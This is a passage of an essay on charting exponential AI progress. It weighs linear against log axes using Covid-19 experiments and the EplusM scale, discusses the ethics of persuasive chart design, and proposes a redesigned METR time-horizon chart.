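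Someone can calculate the doublings correctly and still make a poor forecast, because growth may not continue at the same rate. Five doublings would have multiplied the cases by 32, but growth slowed in the following weeks. The effect on policy support may not carry over to AI either. Infections were themselves harmful and people had already heard of a measure that would reduce them, whereas a longer time horizon is not harmful in itself and people disagree about what governments should do about it.

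The question a chart answers may matter as much as the way it describes growth. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports an experiment with 459 people. Half were the Swiss students who estimated infections after 30 days, and the other half estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases. The table shows how many people in each group underestimated how fast the disease would spread.

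| Description of growth | Estimated too few cases after 30 days | Estimated too long a time to reach a million |
|---|---|---|
| 26 per cent a day | 90% | 42% |
| Doubling every three days | 67% | 21% |

Questions about time also helped students see the benefit of slowing the disease. Mitigation measures would have prevented about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median estimate was 8,600 among students given growth rates and 82,000 among those given doubling times. The same measures would have delayed the millionth case by about 50 days, and the median estimates were 60 days in the growth-rate group and 50 in the doubling-time group. The correct answers were round numbers, so lucky guesses may have made the results look better. Still, the experiment suggests that an AI chart should give the doubling time and show when the trend would reach a familiar level, rather than give a growth rate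 and a large number for some future year.

### Changing the scale

Some researchers would replace the log axis. *Lost in Magnitudes* defines a scale called EplusM, short for exponent plus mantissa. It keeps 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 equally far apart, as on a log axis, but spaces the values between two labels evenly. If a value is m × 10^e, with m between 1 and 10, its height is e + (m − 1)/9. The point halfway between 100 and 1,000 is therefore 550, whereas on a log axis it is about 316. Many of the Vilnius students read their log charts as if values were evenly spaced between labels, which would be correct on this scale.

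*Challenging the Logarithmic Scale for Bar Charts with Orders of Magnitude Values* (Batziakoudi, Rey and Fekete, 2025) compared EplusM with a log scale in an online experiment with 112 people. Participants read values from bar charts and estimated differences or ratios between them. They preferred the EplusM charts, found them less demanding and felt more confident using them. They also performed at least as well as with the log scale. A version that divided the bars into countable bricks raised confidence further. Another, with separate panels for thousands, millions and billions, produced accurate answers but was less popular.

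EplusM is a poor choice for trend lines, which these researchers did not test. The invented series doubles six times, from 1 to 64. On a log axis, each doubling rises by 0.30 of the distance between two labels. On EplusM, the doublings rise by 0.11, 0.22, 0.44, 0.29, 0.18 and 0.36. Steady growth would look like surges and slowdowns, and readers could no longer spot a real change by a bend in the line. EplusM would suit a bar chart comparing a few AI models better than a chart of progress over time.

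### Linear or log by default

After their Covid-19 survey, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) called on the media and government agencies to use linear graphs. In a separate article, Romano and Sotis (2020) recommended always using a linear scale, or at least showing both linear and log scales. They argued that people should be able to base their policy preferences on information they understand. An earlier version of Ryan and Evers' paper, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, advised using log graphs in public communication only when necessary.

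AI charts may be one case where a log axis is necessary. The Information reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). On a linear axis from 0 to 40 hours, almost three years of progress, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, would fit into the bottom eighth of the chart.

On a linear chart, steady doubling looks like a sudden take-off whenever the chart is drawn, so the shape is weak evidence that anything unusual is happening now. Readers in 2024, 2025 and 2026 could each have concluded that the change had just begun. People find a linear chart easier to read than a logarithmic one, but it is more misleading for anyone asking whether progress is speeding up.

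Hours of task length do not add up in the way that deaths do, even if most of the hours were added in the past year, as supporters of linear axes could point out. Each death in an epidemic is a loss of the same kind, while nobody knows whether the step from 10 to 20 hours matters as much as the step from 20 to 30. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability avoids this problem. If so, neither axis shows the true shape of AI progress, and the choice of axis should depend on whether the chart is about the pace of change or the length of tasks.

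Showing both axes is an obvious compromise, but no one in the Covid-19 axis experiments had both versions available while making judgements. *A Lie Reveals the Truth* provides the closest evidence, finding that seeing the full axis after a truncated one reduced the exaggeration. Two panels might have a similar effect, or readers might remember only the more dramatic one. A button for switching axes saves space, but people who never press it will see only the default, so showing both panels at once seems safer where there is room.

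### Choosing an axis for its effect

If linear charts make people rate a danger higher, the choice of axis can sway the public without any change to the data. A campaigner who thinks the public is too calm about AI has a reason to use a linear chart, and a company that wants to calm the public has an equally good reason to use a log axis.

*Five rules for evidence communication* (2020), by Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman and colleagues, advises communicators to inform people instead of persuading them, to offer balance without false balance, to disclose uncertainty, to state how good the evidence is, and to warn people about likely misinformation. On this view, a designer should judge a chart by whether people understand it better, not by whether it makes them more or less worried.

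No display is completely neutral. Writing about Covid-19 risks, Freeman and colleagues describe a range from purely persuasive messages to purely informative ones, and admit that it may be impossible to choose context that informs without persuading. They recommend giving a risk mainly as a percentage, but adding the expected number of people out of 10,000 as a contrast, because that format makes the same risk seem higher. Designers can apply the same idea to a trend chart by showing the data on both a linear and a log axis.

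Persuasion is easier to justify when the danger is immediate and experts agree on what people should do, as in an evacuation. But people disagree about how dangerous AI is and how to respond, so a designer who aims for a particular level of worry is taking a side. Some readers will also trust a chart less if they notice that the designer is trying to influence them.

Designers can check for bias by imagining the same chart with a trend they don't welcome. Someone who uses a linear axis for AI's abilities should be willing to use one for spending on AI safety, if that is also growing exponentially. Giving the reason for the axis in the caption also helps. A designer can print that a log axis makes it easier to see whether the pace has changed, but not that a linear axis was chosen because it looks more frightening.

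Lammers and colleagues' experiments are a harder case because correcting people's misunderstanding of exponential growth also increased their support for a policy. The correction is still acceptable, because a designer who explains exponential growth accurately is informing people, whatever they go on to support. Explaining it only when that helps one side would be persuasion.

### The time-horizon chart redrawn

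The table applies these findings to METR's chart. "Tested" means that the choice helped people in an experiment on another topic. "Inferred" means that the choice is based on related experiments, reporting errors or how METR collected the data. "Judgement" means that the evidence doesn't settle the choice, so the designer has to decide.

| Part of the chart | Proposed design | Basis |
|---|---|---|
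| Title | "Length of software tasks that AI models complete half the time" | Inferred |
| Unit | "Time the task takes a skilled person who is new to the project" | Inferred |
| Main panel | Log axis with labels from one minute to one working month | Judgement |
| Side panel | The same points on a linear axis starting at zero | Judgement |
| Key values | Minutes or hours printed next to a few well-known models | Inferred |
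| Pace | Doubling time in words, with the years it covers | Tested |
| Reliability | A second line for tasks completed four times out of five | Judgement |
| Uncertainty | 95 per cent intervals, with a note on what they leave out | Inferred |
| Projection | Two short dashed lines, each labelled with its condition | Inferred |
| Time to a milestone | Months until the trend would reach a working month | Tested |
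| Limits | A note on the kinds of work the chart does not measure | Judgement |
| Causes | A note on what could speed up or slow down the trend | Inferred |

Reporters shorten a chart's title and unit, so a title that names the unit gives them an accurate phrase to copy. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told its audience that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. The length of the software tasks AI could complete had doubled.

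A doubling time should be given with the dates it covers. Coast FM reported a doubling time of seven months, while Newsroom America wrote that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. Both figures can be right, because METR calculated 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and growth was faster in the later years. But a reader who meets the two figures in different articles could think that one outlet had made a mistake or that progress had suddenly accelerated.

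Printed values let people see how long a task is without interpreting the axis, which many readers of log charts get wrong. Labels such as "one hour", "one working day" and "one working week" should also make the log axis easier to use. *Cognitive and psychological science insights to improve climate change data visualization* (2016), by Jordan Harold and colleagues, draws on research into perception and comprehension to give similar advice for climate graphics, recommending that they direct attention to the important features and use text to support the reader's understanding. The linear panel can be smaller, since it is mainly there to show how much longer the latest tasks are.

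Different symbols should mark results from different sets of tasks. METR did not remeasure its oldest models when it enlarged the suite in January 2026, so its trend since 2019 combines old and new estimates. The chart should also show a version date, because the correction in March 2026 changed points that METR had already published. METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models, so a gap between points does not necessarily mean that nothing improved.

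An interval is essential for the newest models, because a dot alone would hide how uncertain estimates such as Claude Opus 4.6's are. METR's intervals leave out some sources of error. ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks widened the intervals by 14 per cent, but that a systematic timing error could matter far more. A note could say, "Bars do not include possible errors in how long people need for the tasks." In the Covid-19 forecasting experiment, showing an interval slightly lowered perceived risk, but under the rules on evidence communication this would not be a reason to leave it out.

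The second line, for an 80 per cent success rate, reminds readers that completing a task half the time is not reliable performance. It also adds clutter, and METR calculates both lines from the same fitted curve. Whether to include it depends on what readers need. In a very small chart, a sentence giving the latest model's 80 per cent horizon might work better.

The dashed lines should show that the forecast depends on an assumption. Suppose the latest model has a horizon of 40 hours and a working month is about 170 hours. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the trend will reach a working month in about seven and a half months. If the doubling time returns to seven months, it will take about fourteen and a half months. Climate scientists similarly draw a separate temperature path for each emissions scenario. Extending the lines by a year or so would let readers compare them with new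 results fairly soon, though the exact length is a matter of judgement.

The same method would have worked reasonably well in February 2026. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the projection for nine months later is about 29 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 57 with a four-month one. The working week reported in November falls between them. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then and the starting value was very uncertain.

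Longer tasks may also change what the scale measures. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as tests grow to include longer tasks. These plots show whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. They would clutter a chart for the general public, but a link to them would let specialists check the axis.

The note on limits could read: "This chart covers clearly defined software tasks. It does not show how well AI does whole jobs." METR has found that AI performance drops substantially when the work is scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Naam's workplace figures are consistent with this, but adding them to the chart as another line would compare different kinds of work and different measures of success.

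The note on causes should cover what could speed up or slow the trend. AI could speed up its own development. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Less investment, a shortage of chips or an agreement between governments could slow the trend. The experiments on climate messages suggest that people are less willing to act when they read that action is useless, so a chart should not imply that the trend is beyond anyone's control. It also should not imply that a particular policy is certain to work.

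Without recommending a slowdown, a designer can describe its possible effect as time gained, the wording that worked best for the Swiss students. In this example, lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to seven months would delay the arrival of month-long tasks by about seven months. Readers can then decide whether the delay would be worth the drawbacks.
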